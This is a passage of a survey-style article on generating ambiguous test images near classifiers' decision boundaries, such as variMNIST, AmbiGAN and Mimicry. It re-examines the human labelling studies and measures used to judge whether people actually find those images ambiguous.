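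The average scores don't show how many of AmbiGAN's pictures score 0.5 because the classifiers disagree. The small training sets make some disagreement likely, and more data would probably remove part of it. Teixeira and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt network, which was nearly certain about most of the 9-and-8 pictures. They treat this as overconfidence, but it also means the pictures are not universally ambiguous by the researchers' own definition. They acknowledge that their fifty classifiers may not represent all others.

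AmbiGAN also only partly avoids the circularity problem. It makes pictures without the classifier under test, but it uses scores from other classifiers, and a supervisor that averages the scores of several networks would use much the same signal.

AmbiGAN's pictures appear fairly realistic. To measure how much adding ambiguity reduced their realism, Teixeira and colleagues compared their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) with that of pictures the same GAN made before the fifty classifiers influenced it.

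| Classes | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 3.19 | 17.67 |
| Dress and T-shirt | 11.77 | 33.96 |
| Pneumonia and normal chest X-rays | 17.32 | 18.64 |

Some increase in FID is expected for in-between pictures. The FID was much higher for the 8s and 9s in Ambiguous-MNIST, at 74.40, than for AmbiGAN's pictures, but two other measures, of quality and diversity, hardly differed between the two datasets. Part of the FID gap may arise because the researchers selected Ambiguous-MNIST pictures labelled "8" or "9", which could include one halfway between an 8 and a 3, while AmbiGAN's generator had trained only on real 8s and 9s.

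FID rose least for the chest X-rays, but Teixeira and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure ambiguity. Most people can judge whether a digit looks like both an 8 and a 9, but it would take radiologists to judge whether an X-ray could plausibly show either pneumonia or a healthy lung. Teixeira and colleagues suggest human labelling as a further check on these pictures.

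## Do people still recognise the generated inputs?

People looking at a generated digit may see no digit, clearly see one digit, or see a shape that could be either of two digits. Only the third case is ambiguous. Most human studies of generated inputs have instead measured validity (whether people see any class from the task) and label preservation (whether they still see the class that the picture started with). These measures can expose a bad test case, but they can't identify an ambiguous one, because a picture that scores perfectly on both is clear.

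### An early failure with human labellers

Baum and Lang (1992) ran into this problem long before modern generators existed. They wanted a program to learn to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 4 and 7, by making its own images and asking people to label them (membership queries). The program started from one real image of each digit and looked for a flat boundary between the 4s and the 7s in the space of all images. In theory, it could find points on this boundary by binary search along the line between the two images, as long as someone labelled the image at each step correctly.

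In *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, Bary (2015) quotes Baum and Lang, who expected mistakes if people had to label images flashed up one at a time. They therefore let each person scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that "seemed to lie right at the edge of recognizability". This is an odd request, because a 5 that gradually turns into a 7 may stop looking like a 5 well before it starts to look like a 7. The edge of recognisability would then be where the images become meaningless, rather than where both readings are equally good.

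The boundary built from people's clicks did worse than three standard methods that learned from extra real examples. It also did worse than a rule that used no human answers and cut the line between the two starting images in half at a right angle. It beat only a randomly tilted cut through the midpoint.

Later accounts explain the failure differently. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question was about a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered very inconsistently. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) states that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only artificial hybrids. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) gives the example of a fusion of 3 and 5 that nobody can label properly because it isn't a recognisable digit.

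Inconsistent answers don't show whether the images were ambiguous or meaningless, because people forced to choose will answer inconsistently in either case. Angluin and colleagues add that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, so even well-drawn images might have produced inconsistent answers. Bary also objects that the clicking task was unintuitive and that the program, unlike its three competitors, did not learn from any extra real examples. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against showing people synthetic images in general.

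It still led many researchers to choose real, unlabelled examples for people to label. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012), which Bary built on, allows made-up examples only if they are close to real ones. Angluin and colleagues let people answer "I don't know", and then accept any label the finished classifier gives those images. That is sensible for training but less useful to a tester looking for ambiguity, since people could say "I don't know" about a blot as well as about a digit halfway between 5 and 7.

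### Readable pictures that have changed class

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 online workers about the output of five test generators. These were DeepJanus; SINVAD; DeepXplore, which changes an image's brightness or covers parts of it; DLFuzz, which adds faint noise; and Feature Perturbations, which alters the signals inside a GAN. Each generator made 100 pictures from 5s in MNIST and 100 from 5s in SVHN, a collection of house numbers. All except DeepJanus also made 20 pictures of pizza from ImageNet. The classifier under test had given every picture a label other than "5" or "pizza", so each one was a supposed fault.

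Two people saw each picture. For the digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said that the picture didn't show a digit of the right kind. Riccio and Tonella dropped pictures that only one of the two considered valid. This removed 1% to 7% of each generator's MNIST pictures, but 24% to 32% of its house numbers.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: valid ones that kept the label | SVHN: valid | SVHN: valid ones that kept the label |
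|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

People could read nearly all the MNIST digits from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, but little more than half of those digits were still 5s. This naturally happens when searching a generative model's latent space, because generating a good 6 is an easy way to make the classifier output "6". DLFuzz only adds noise, so it cannot redraw the digit.

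SINVAD's house-number results show most clearly why checking validity alone is not enough. The two assessors agreed that 67 of the 100 pictures were valid, but only about six of those still showed a 5. A tester who counted all 100 changed predictions as faults would have been wrong about most of them.

On ImageNet, SINVAD had the opposite problem. Assessors agreed on only half of its 20 pictures and judged six valid, five of which still showed a pizza. On the same task, all 20 pictures from Feature Perturbations were valid and still showed a pizza. According to Riccio and Tonella, the results differ because Feature Perturbations keeps the signals inside the generative model within the range seen in training and SINVAD doesn't.

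### The benchmark with 364 assessors

Whole tools differ in more than their generative model, so it is hard to tell what effect the model has. To test this, Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model. They started from up to 100 correctly classified pictures for each model and task, and tried small and large changes to the latent codes. Then 364 online workers judged the pictures the classifier got wrong, again with two people per picture.

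The autoencoder search on MNIST found only four supposed failures from 99 starting digits when it made small changes, but found one for every starting digit when it made large changes. The table gives the results for large changes. Each cell lists the number of supposed failures, how many were judged valid, and how many of those also kept their label.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
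|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

People confirmed 36 of the autoencoder's 99 supposed failures on MNIST. Another 37 were readable but had lost their label. The remaining 26 include both pictures that both assessors rejected and pictures that only one rejected, because Maryam and colleagues kept disputed pictures in the total when they calculated percentages. Riccio and Tonella excluded disputed pictures, so the validity figures in the two studies are not directly comparable. Both studies found that about half of the readable digits from an autoencoder search had lost their label.

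The diffusion model was the worst of the three on MNIST and the best on photographs. On CIFAR-10, people confirmed 37 of its failures, compared with five for the GAN and four for the autoencoder. The paper's text reports that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN, but 32 is the difference between the counts, and the ratio is about seven. On ImageNet, the diffusion model kept the label in 63 of 73 pizza pictures. People judged 82 of its 87 teddy bear pictures valid, but only 46 kept the label.

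The diffusion model had two advantages on photographs, neither of which helps much with small greyscale digits. Maryam and colleagues adapted a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on a huge number of colour images, whereas they trained each autoencoder on a single dataset. The text prompt also included the name of the intended class throughout the search.

The answer options may also have raised the ImageNet figures. Assessors could choose from a short list of named classes or answer "another real-world object". If that answer counted as valid, a picture only had to show some recognisable object, which is a lower standard than looking like one of ten digits.

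### Why these studies cannot measure ambiguity

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label". Taken literally, this makes every ambiguous picture invalid, since nobody can confidently choose between its two readings. Their questionnaire was less strict because it didn't ask about confidence. A person torn between 5 and 6 had to choose one or say the picture wasn't a digit, and their answer was recorded in the same way as that of someone who had no doubt.

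Having only two assessors makes this worse. Suppose a share *p* of people would call a picture a 5 and the rest would call it a 6. The chance that two random people disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. If a generator made 100 pictures with *p* = 1/2, both assessors would choose "5" for about 25 of them and "6" for about 25. A study with this design would record the first 25 as clear pictures that kept their label and the other 25 as clear pictures that lost it.

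The assessors would split over the remaining 50, choosing different digits, and these pictures would be the most useful to a researcher interested in ambiguity. Both assessors chose a digit, so they agreed that the picture was valid. If the researchers treated different digits as a disagreement, they excluded the picture. If they didn't, it probably counted as valid but not label-preserving. In the autoencoder's MNIST results, ambiguous pictures could therefore be among the 26 with the scribbles or among the 37 with the clear 6s. Publishing the number of splits would have roughly shown how much ambiguity there was overall, though not which pictures were ambiguous.

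Excluding pictures that people disagree about is reasonable when counting faults, because a classifier has made no definite mistake on such a picture. But it also removes part of the evidence for the claim that generated inputs are hard for people.

Other questionnaires merge the verdicts differently. Merabishvili and colleagues gave two assessors a folder of generated pictures for each class and asked whether each picture was a valid example of that class. Without a limit on the latent codes, 11 of 25 MNIST pictures passed. Pulling the codes towards the generator's average raised the share to as much as 80%. This helps anyone who wants clear test cases, but a "no" could mean that the picture was a scribble, a good example of another digit, or halfway between two digits.

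In their study of HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues let people answer "unsure", and they call the share of such answers the ambiguity score. They treat a lower score as better because a high one may mean the pictures are nonsensical. That suits a method meant to keep the original class. But "unsure" means unsure whether the original class is still present, and people could give that answer for a shapeless blur as well as for a picture with two good readings. They asked about realism separately, which is sensible because a cartoon teddy bear can be unrealistic but easy to recognise.

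### When people can choose several classes

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* came closer to measuring ambiguity. Participants selected every class they could recognise in a picture, or "not applicable" if they recognised none, so someone who saw both a 5 and a 6 could select both. The pictures were also more relevant, because Mimicry searches for ties between classes rather than mistakes. For each dataset, about 20 people passed the attention check, and they rated ten random pictures from each tool.

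| Dataset | Tool | Original class | Rival class | Any class in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| | SINVAD | 36% | 27% | 79% |
| | DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 42% | 28% | 94% |
| | SINVAD | 27% | 21% | 76% |
| | DeepJanus | 27% | 21% | 82% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| | SINVAD | 13% | 23% | 67% |
| | DeepJanus | 33% | 8% | 79% |
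| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| | SINVAD | 26% | 12% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 71% |
| | SINVAD | 24% | 6% | 71% |

Mimicry's MNIST result looks like what a boundary tester would hope for. Nearly everyone recognised a digit, and people saw the original digit about as often as the rival. Mimicry reports the sum of the two shares, 88%, as "boundary preservation".

Very different sets of pictures could produce these averages. All ten pictures might be balanced between two digits, or about half might be clear examples of the original digit and the rest clear examples of the rival, so that nobody hesitated over any of them. The sum can't distinguish these cases because it counts one person who chose both digits the same as two people who chose one each. The share of answers that named both digits could be anything from zero to 42%. The researchers collected the answers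 needed to separate these cases, but their table combines those answers.

The results for photographs are more informative, because they count against the idea that people are torn between two classes whenever the classifier is. Mimicry's CIFAR-10 pictures were very close to the decision boundary, but people chose the original class five times as often as the rival (47% against 9%). In at least 24% of the answers, people recognised only some third class. With ten pictures, each one can move an average by up to ten percentage points, so the exact ratio means little. But it would take several unusual pictures to produce a gap this large.

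On ImageNet, people saw one of the two intended classes in at most a quarter of Mimicry's cases, although 71% of the answers named some class. The ten classes were mostly fish, sharks, rays and poultry, so a strange grey shape in water could easily pass for one of them. SINVAD did slightly better, with the two intended classes adding up to 31%. The researchers think this is because SINVAD mainly blurs an existing photograph, leaving enough of it to recognise, while Mimicry mixes features of two classes and may produce something unfamiliar. They describe generating clear boundary images at high resolution as an open problem.

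### What automatic checks can replace

Asking people is slow, so several groups use programs to reject invalid pictures. Riccio and Tonella tested two such programs, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder on the same data as the classifier and measure how well it rebuilds a new picture. A picture that it rebuilds badly is probably unlike the training data. DAIV sets its cut-off by comparing training pictures with pictures known to be invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle needs only the training pictures. It fits a probability distribution to their reconstruction errors and sets the cut-off so that only a chosen share of them would be rejected, which was 0.01% in this test.

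Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people on 78% of pictures on average, which they call a good match, but a program that accepted every picture would have agreed with people on about 88%, averaged in the same way across the three datasets. On MNIST, both validators accepted all 19 pictures that people judged invalid, and people judged valid all 138 pictures that DAIV rejected and all 60 that SelfOracle rejected.

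The validators fail because they check low-level features, while people look for a digit. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so faint noise makes a picture unusual without making it hard to read. This is probably why DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 undisputed digits. DeepJanus draws house numbers in plain black and white. SelfOracle accepted one of these and DAIV accepted none, but people agreed on 76 of them and could read 46 of those. The ImageNet training photographs are so varied that both autoencoders could rebuild almost anything, so the validators accepted all 80 generated pictures, including some of SINVAD's that people saw as an incoherent patchwork.

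These validators are also least useful for the generators that matter most here. An autoencoder or GAN trained on the classifier's data produces pictures with the same low-level features as that data, so a validator trained on the same data will nearly always accept them. It would accept a clear 5, a clear 6 and a smooth shape between the two. At best, it can detect that a picture differs from the training data, but not whether people can read the picture or whether it has kept its label.

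An object detector comes closer to checking the label. Sivakumar and colleagues use one to check their generated pictures, and it rejects a picture in which a dragonfly is hard to make out against a turtle. This helps ensure that a classifier's wrong answer is a real fault, but it may also discard pictures that people would find difficult. Detecting a dragonfly also doesn't rule out that the same shape could be seen as something else.

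The Mimicry paper suggests using large language models as judges to supplement human ratings of complex pictures. Such a model could be asked about both classes, but someone would first have to compare its answers with people's on ambiguous pictures, since it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Riccio and Tonella recommend building human judgements into the validators, and the filter that Wei and colleagues used with guided diffusion does this. That filter can remove many of the scribbles before anyone looks at them, but it predicts only whether people would see a digit, not which digit they would see or whether they would agree.

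## Do people disagree about inputs made at a model's decision boundary?

Researchers first claimed that images generated at a model's decision boundary are hard for people after looking at their own generated images. Both *GASTeN* and the AmbiGuess study by Weiss and colleagues relied on manual inspection. Teixeira and colleagues later described AmbiGAN's mixtures of 8 and 9 as ambiguous "even for human observers", also based on visual inspection. They had picked classes that look alike to make inspection easier.

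Inspecting pictures can show that some are confusing, but it is a poor guide to how many are, because the inspectors know which digits each picture is supposed to combine. Weiss and colleagues describe an AmbiGuess picture in which a viewer told to expect a 1 and a 4 can find both, but other people might see no valid digit.

Weiss and colleagues also make a narrower claim than some later papers. They expect truly ambiguous pictures to lie near the boundary of a well-trained classifier, but they warn against assuming the converse, that pictures near the boundary are ambiguous. The claim that people disagree about inputs made at the boundary depends on that converse.

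### Disagreement, hesitation and error

People can disagree about a picture without any of them hesitating. Some people write a 1 with a long upstroke, and others write it as a plain vertical line, so when shown a vertical line with a medium-sized flag at the top, some may answer "1" and others "7", all immediately and with complete confidence. Everyone may also read a smudged 5 correctly, but only after a pause. Entropy calculated from people's answers picks out only the line with the flag, and response time picks out only the smudged 5.

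Error is harder to use than disagreement because it requires a correct answer, and an image of a 5 may no longer show a 5 after it is altered. Treating the majority's answer as correct avoids this problem, but the error rate is then the share of people who gave a different answer, which is a measure of disagreement.

The wording of the question matters too. Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9, because people asked to tick all the options that apply tend to stop at the first plausible one. They did not ask for percentages because people are bad at putting numbers on their own certainty. Their format also separates ambiguous pictures from meaningless ones, since anyone who answers "no" ten times has rejected the picture as a digit. This "not a digit" category accounted for only 1.2% of Ambiguous-MNIST and 0.6% of ordinary MNIST,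 so people who were unsure about the generated pictures were mostly unsure which digit they showed.

Ambiguous-MNIST was not aimed at the boundary of any particular classifier, however. The largest experiment on pictures that were is variMNIST.

### The variMNIST experiment

Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people online to identify the 20,000 digits they had made with guided diffusion. Each person was given 500 trials. In each trial, they saw a cross for 300 milliseconds, then a picture with ten buttons labelled 0 to 9, and chose one with no time limit. Ten trials in each session were attention checks, and Wei and colleagues excluded the 154 people who got fewer than 70% of these right. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 pictures, an average of 5.9 per picture.

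Participants did not have the option to answer "not a digit". Wei and colleagues relied instead on the filter described earlier to remove pictures that didn't look like digits. They had trained it on 276 people's answers to the question "Is this image a digit?", and its scores correlated at 0.80 with the share of people who said yes. But a picture needed a score of only 0.5 to pass, so the set may include some that nearly half of people would not call a digit.

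They sorted the pictures into three outcomes, based on the two digits that each picture was meant to resemble:

- **Success:** at least 80% of the answers name one of the two digits, and each digit gets at least 10%.
- **Bias:** at least 80% of the answers name one of the two digits, but one of them gets less than 10%.
- **Failure:** less than 80% of the answers name either digit.

Nearly 80% of the pictures counted as success or bias, and the rest were failures. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the guidance influenced what people saw. It is weak evidence that the pictures were hard to read, because a picture that everyone reads as a plain 3, even an ordinary MNIST 3, would count as bias if 3 was one of the intended digits.

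They also report that more than half of the pictures had an entropy well above zero. With six answers, the entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and at least 0.65 bits if anyone differs. So this finding means only that more than half of the pictures got at least one differing answer.

### One dissenting answer out of six

A single dissenter who picks the other intended digit is enough to meet the 10% threshold for any picture with up to ten answers. With six answers, for example, one dissenter makes up 17%. Wei and colleagues nevertheless describe a success as a balanced choice between the two digits.

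Suppose six people see a picture that was meant to look like either a 4 or a 9 but is clearly a 4. If each has a 5% chance of answering "9" by mistake, the chance that at least one does, which would count as a success, is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the chance of a success falls to 3%. The table gives the results for three error rates. It also gives them under a stricter rule that requires at least two answers for each of the two digits.

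| Chance of a mistake per answer | "Success", if mistakes are spread over all digits | "Success", if all mistakes name the other intended digit | Same, but with at least two answers required for each digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| 5% | 3% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% | 47% | 11% |

The original rule otherwise works well. It would pass a picture that divides people evenly 97% of the time. It would pass a blot that people guessed at randomly less than 1% of the time, because their answers would be scattered over too many digits. Its only weakness is with fairly clear pictures that an occasional person reads differently. Requiring two answers for each digit would remove most of these, but an evenly divided picture would then pass only 78% of the time. Wei and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can recount the outcomes with a different rule.

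The attention checks allow for many mistakes, since a person could miss three of the ten pictures and stay in the study. Someone who got only half of such pictures right would still have a 17% chance of passing. And 38% of the recruits failed, which suggests that many people weren't paying much attention.

The results for individual pairs of digits suggest a lower rate of random mistakes among the participants who remained. For 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8, fewer than 3% of the pictures were successes. If most of these pictures looked like one of their two intended digits, random mistakes can't have affected much more than 5% of answers. Pressing the wrong key was apparently rare too, since 7 and 8 had few successes even though their keys are next to each other on a keyboard, which many participants may have used.

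More than 35% of the pictures were successes for three pairs of digits: 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9. Random mistakes at a rate of 5% could make only about 3% of pictures successes, so people must have read some of these pictures differently. But most people may still have agreed on each picture. If 93% of people saw a 1 in each picture meant to mix a 1 and a 7, and the other 7% saw a 7, about 35% of those pictures would still count as successes.

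Response times also suggest that some of the disagreement was real. Most answers took between half a second and a second and a half, and people tended to take longer on pictures with higher entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.55. One person pressing the wrong key on a clear digit shouldn't slow down the others. A malformed digit would slow people down even if it didn't have two plausible readings, so the correlation is better evidence against careless answers than for ambiguity between two digits.

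A baseline of ordinary digits would have settled much of this. Wei and colleagues used ten chosen MNIST images as attention checks in the experiment that asked whether pictures were digits, and probably used similar ones in the recognition experiment. But they used the checks only to screen participants and give no entropy or success rate for ordinary digits. Such a baseline can be far from zero, as it was for the ordinary digits that Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel, although that set included hard ones by design.

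### Which classifiers' boundaries divided people?

Controversial guidance produced more successes than uncertainty guidance, with similar rates of bias. People disagreed more often about pictures on which two classifiers confidently contradicted each other than about pictures on which one classifier was unsure. This is some evidence against the idea that a classifier's low-confidence region is the place to look for pictures that divide people, because only the pictures made with uncertainty guidance lie in that region.

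The mix of digit pairs could explain part of this difference. Success rates ranged from under 3% to over 35% across pairs, and the filtering left different numbers of each pair in the two sets. Comparing the two kinds of guidance one pair at a time would be fairer.

The choice of classifier also mattered. With uncertainty guidance, CORNet, a small convolutional network loosely modelled on the primate visual system, produced the most successes, and LRM, a logistic regression model, produced the fewest. With controversial guidance, pairing CORNet with VGG, another convolutional network, gave the highest rate of success and the lowest rate of bias. Pairing CORNet or VGG with one of the other classifiers gave a relatively high rate of bias.

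Wei and colleagues also measured how often people chose the digit that each classifier had been steered towards in the controversial pictures.

| Classifier | Accuracy on MNIST | Share of answers matching its digit |
|---|---|---|
| CORNet | 98.9% | nearly 60% |
| VGG | 98.2% | nearly 60% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 98.3% | about 30% |
| Vision transformer | 97.2% | about 30% |
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | about 20% |

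If VGG labels a picture "3" and the logistic regression model labels it "7", people will usually say "3", so the weaker model is simply wrong. If VGG and CORNet contradict each other, people are more likely to be divided. Accuracy doesn't fully explain why people agree with some models more than others, because the multi-layer perceptron is as accurate as VGG on ordinary digits but matched people's answers half as often. Convolutional networks build their answers from small local patterns, which may bring them closer to how people read strokes, but five classifiers are too few to be sure.

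### A comparison with ordinary digits

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) is a smaller study of SINVAD that has the baseline variMNIST lacks. The researchers took 100 ordinary MNIST digits and used SINVAD to move each one to a classifier's decision boundary. In a larger set of SINVAD digits, the classifier's top two scores differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test digits. The researchers also used two adversarial attacks, FGSM and C&W, which change the pixels directly, to make two more versions of each of the 100 digits. Both attacks aimed for the boundary between the same two classes. The researchers did the same with 100 handwritten letters.

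About 300 online workers per dataset rated how much each picture resembled the original class and the rival class, on scales from 1 to 5. Each altered picture got about 30 ratings and each ordinary one about 10. The confusion score for one person's ratings is

5 − |rating for the rival class − rating for the original class|

If a person rates a picture 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", the confusion score is 1, the lowest possible. If they rate it 3 for both, the score is 5.

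SINVAD's version had the highest average score of the four in 55% of the digit sets and 58% of the letter sets, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The ordinary picture scored highest in some sets, and a few of those pictures were already hard to read. SINVAD's lead over FGSM, the closest competitor, was statistically significant but small to medium in size.

This is good evidence that people find some boundary pictures harder than ordinary digits. It also shows that aiming for the boundary isn't enough to make a picture hard for people. All three altered versions started from the same digit and were aimed at the same boundary, but those made by changing pixels confused people less than those made in the latent space of a generative model.

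A blot could also get a high confusion score, since a person might give it 1 for both classes. Kang and colleagues checked for this by adding the two ratings. A blot would total 2, while a clear digit (5 and 1) and an evenly ambiguous one (3 and 3) would both total 6. SINVAD's digits averaged 6.12 and ordinary digits 6.24, so few of SINVAD's digits could have been blots.

The confusion score has a limitation too, because it doesn't detect disagreement between raters who are each sure of their answer. If half of the raters are sure that a picture is a 7 and the other half are sure it's a 9, each rater produces a score of 1. The score measures whether a single person sees both digits, so that study supports a different claim about people than variMNIST, which measures whether different people choose different digits.

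Kang and colleagues also timed the raters, who took an average of 6.13 seconds for an ordinary digit, 6.69 for C&W, 6.90 for FGSM and 7.20 for SINVAD. FGSM mostly adds noise, yet it added nearly three-quarters as much time as SINVAD did. The 0.3-second difference between the two was statistically significant for digits but tiny compared with the variation between answers, and the similar difference for letters was not significant. Raters seem to take longer mainly because a picture looks odd.

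### Can a model predict who will see which digit?

If disagreement came only from careless answers, nobody could predict which person would give which answer. To test whether answers were predictable, Wei and colleagues ran a second experiment with 18 people in a laboratory. They divided them into six groups of three and compared every pair within each group, for a total of 18 pairs.

1. Each person labelled about 500 pictures from variMNIST.
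2. Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict each person's answers. They started from a model already trained on the answers of the whole online group.
3. For each pair of people, they used controversial guidance to make about 180 new pictures, steering one person's model towards one digit and the other person's model towards another.
4. Both people labelled the new pictures.

Here, a success meant that the two people each chose a different one of the two intended digits. Wei and colleagues report that, compared with the variMNIST pictures, the new pictures produced 3 percentage points more successes, 1 point more cases where both people chose the same intended digit, and 4 points fewer failures. The small rise in successes may have nothing to do with individual differences, because the new pictures came from models trained on human answers, and those models may be better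 at making pictures that people in general disagree about.

The direction of the disagreement is more informative. Among the successes, Wei and colleagues counted how often each person chose the digit that their own model had been steered towards, rather than the other person's. This share was about 12 percentage points higher for the new pictures than for the original ones. If the models had learned nothing about the individuals, it should be about 50%, however ambiguous the pictures were. Assuming the share was near 50% for the original pictures, it was about 62% for the new ones, or roughly five successes in the intended direction for every three in the opposite direction.

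That is a modest effect, and with 18 people, each appearing in two pairs, a few unusual participants could strongly influence it. But the main experiment supports the same conclusion. A model trained on one person's answers was about 5 points more accurate on that person's other answers than the group's model was, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 participants. Carelessness can't produce such a consistent gain, so part of the disagreement must come from stable differences between people.

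Those differences may be in how people respond rather than in what they see. For example, a model could learn that someone presses 9 whenever they're unsure. Wei and colleagues suggest that culture and education contribute to the differences. They sorted the participants into eight clusters according to how well one person's model predicted another's answers. The models predicted people in the same cluster better, but this is expected because the clusters were formed on that basis.

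### Photographs and faces

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine broad classes from ImageNet, such as birds, frogs and crabs. They used controversial guidance to make an image code, which a second diffusion model turned into a picture. People disagreed more than they had about digits, and again took longer over pictures with higher entropy. The pairs with the highest success rates were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle.

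Disagreement is harder to interpret for images of animals than for digits. A shape between a 4 and a 9 can be a badly written version of either, but an animal between a bird and a monkey may be neither. Two people could perceive the image the same way and still choose different labels because the list has no better option.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied the method to facial expressions by generating faces between two of six emotions, such as fear and surprise. The 66 of 100 online participants who passed the attention checks gave 22,450 answers on 1,678 faces, or about 13 per face. A face counted as a success if each of its two intended emotions got more than 25% of the answers and the two together got more than 60%.

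A face with 13 answers counts as a success if at least four people choose each of the two intended emotions. If each person had a 10% chance of choosing the other intended emotion by mistake, only about 3% of clear faces would count as successes, compared with 47% of clear digits under variMNIST's rule. A success is therefore much stronger evidence of disagreement in this study than in variMNIST. Success and bias again added up to nearly 80%, but this total still includes faces that people agree on, because a face that everyone sees as afraid counts as bias. Most faces had an entropy between 0.5 and 2, whereas about half of the digits had an entropy near 0. The correlation between entropy and response time was 0.42.

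The faces may not have been very close to the decision boundary. Deng and colleagues kept a face if the classifier's output for each of the two emotions was higher than it was for 75% of real photographs. Few real faces show much disgust, for example, so a face could pass with a fairly low disgust output, even if the output for the other emotion was much higher.

Participants also saw each face for only 200 milliseconds, and they might have disagreed less with a longer look. More importantly, people often disagree about real faces too. Deng and colleagues cite research on individual and cultural differences in reading expressions, but they don't compare their generated faces with ordinary photographs. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from generating faces near the classifier's boundary and how much from asking people to name an emotion after a brief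 look.

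## When do models and people find the same inputs hard?

People disagreed about some of the variMNIST pictures, but classifiers' scores were a poor guide to which ones. For VGG, one of the five digit classifiers in that experiment, Wei and colleagues compared the entropy of the network's scores with the entropy of people's answers. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the pictures in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.08. After they trained VGG further on ordinary MNIST digits mixed with variMNIST pictures that were labelled with people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74.

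### How much of the 0.08 comes from selection?

The selection of pictures depended partly on VGG's scores. VGG was a target for about 6,000 of the 20,000 pictures. For 2,000 of these, made with uncertainty guidance, its top two scores both had to exceed 0.4, so its entropy was at least 0.97 bits. For the other 4,000, made with controversial guidance, its top score had to exceed 0.9, so its entropy was below 0.79 bits. Yet controversial pictures divided people more often. If that also held for the ones that targeted VGG, its entropy would be higher for the group that divided people less often.

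This must have lowered the correlation, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Wei and colleagues made the other 14,000 pictures with different classifiers and did not filter them by VGG's scores. The order within the 6,000 would have to be strongly reversed to hide a good match in the other 14,000. A separate correlation for the 14,000 would show whether there is one.

The small number of answers per picture also can't be the main reason for the weaker correlation before further training. Human entropy is a noisy measure when it is based on about six answers per picture, and noise weakens any correlation, but the correlation reached 0.74 after further training with human entropy computed from the same answers.

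All five classifiers had a positive correlation before that training, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary networks already capture some of the variation in people's answers. VGG captures too little of it to help someone choose pictures to show people.

The 0.74 shows that a network of this design can learn which pictures people disagree about, but that standard training on single labels doesn't teach it to. Pavlovic and colleagues saw a similar change after training a network on people's answers to Ambiguous-MNIST. In both cases, though, the test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures, so a network might do much worse on ambiguous digits made in another way.

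### Ordinary photographs

Natural photographs avoid the selection problem because nobody made them to suit a classifier. The best-known collection with many human labels per image is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019. It covers the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. About 51 people labelled each photograph, choosing among ten classes such as cat, deer and ship.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared these answers with the scores of eight networks from three families. They did the same with FER+, a set of small grey photographs of faces, where up to ten people labelled each face with one of eight emotions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* tested 13 models on whether a statement follows from a text or picture. The table gives the rank correlations between model entropy and human uncertainty. The first two studies measure human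 uncertainty by the entropy of people's answers, while *In the Eye of the Beholder* also uses how confident people were.

| Study | Material | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, VGG before training on people's answers | Generated digits | 0.08 |
| Wei and colleagues, VGG after | Generated digits | 0.74 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | Photographs of objects and animals | 0.24 to 0.35 |
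| Singh and Pakrashi | Faces | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| *In the Eye of the Beholder* | Statements about texts | 0.24 (median) |
| *In the Eye of the Beholder* | Statements about pictures | 0.15 (median) |

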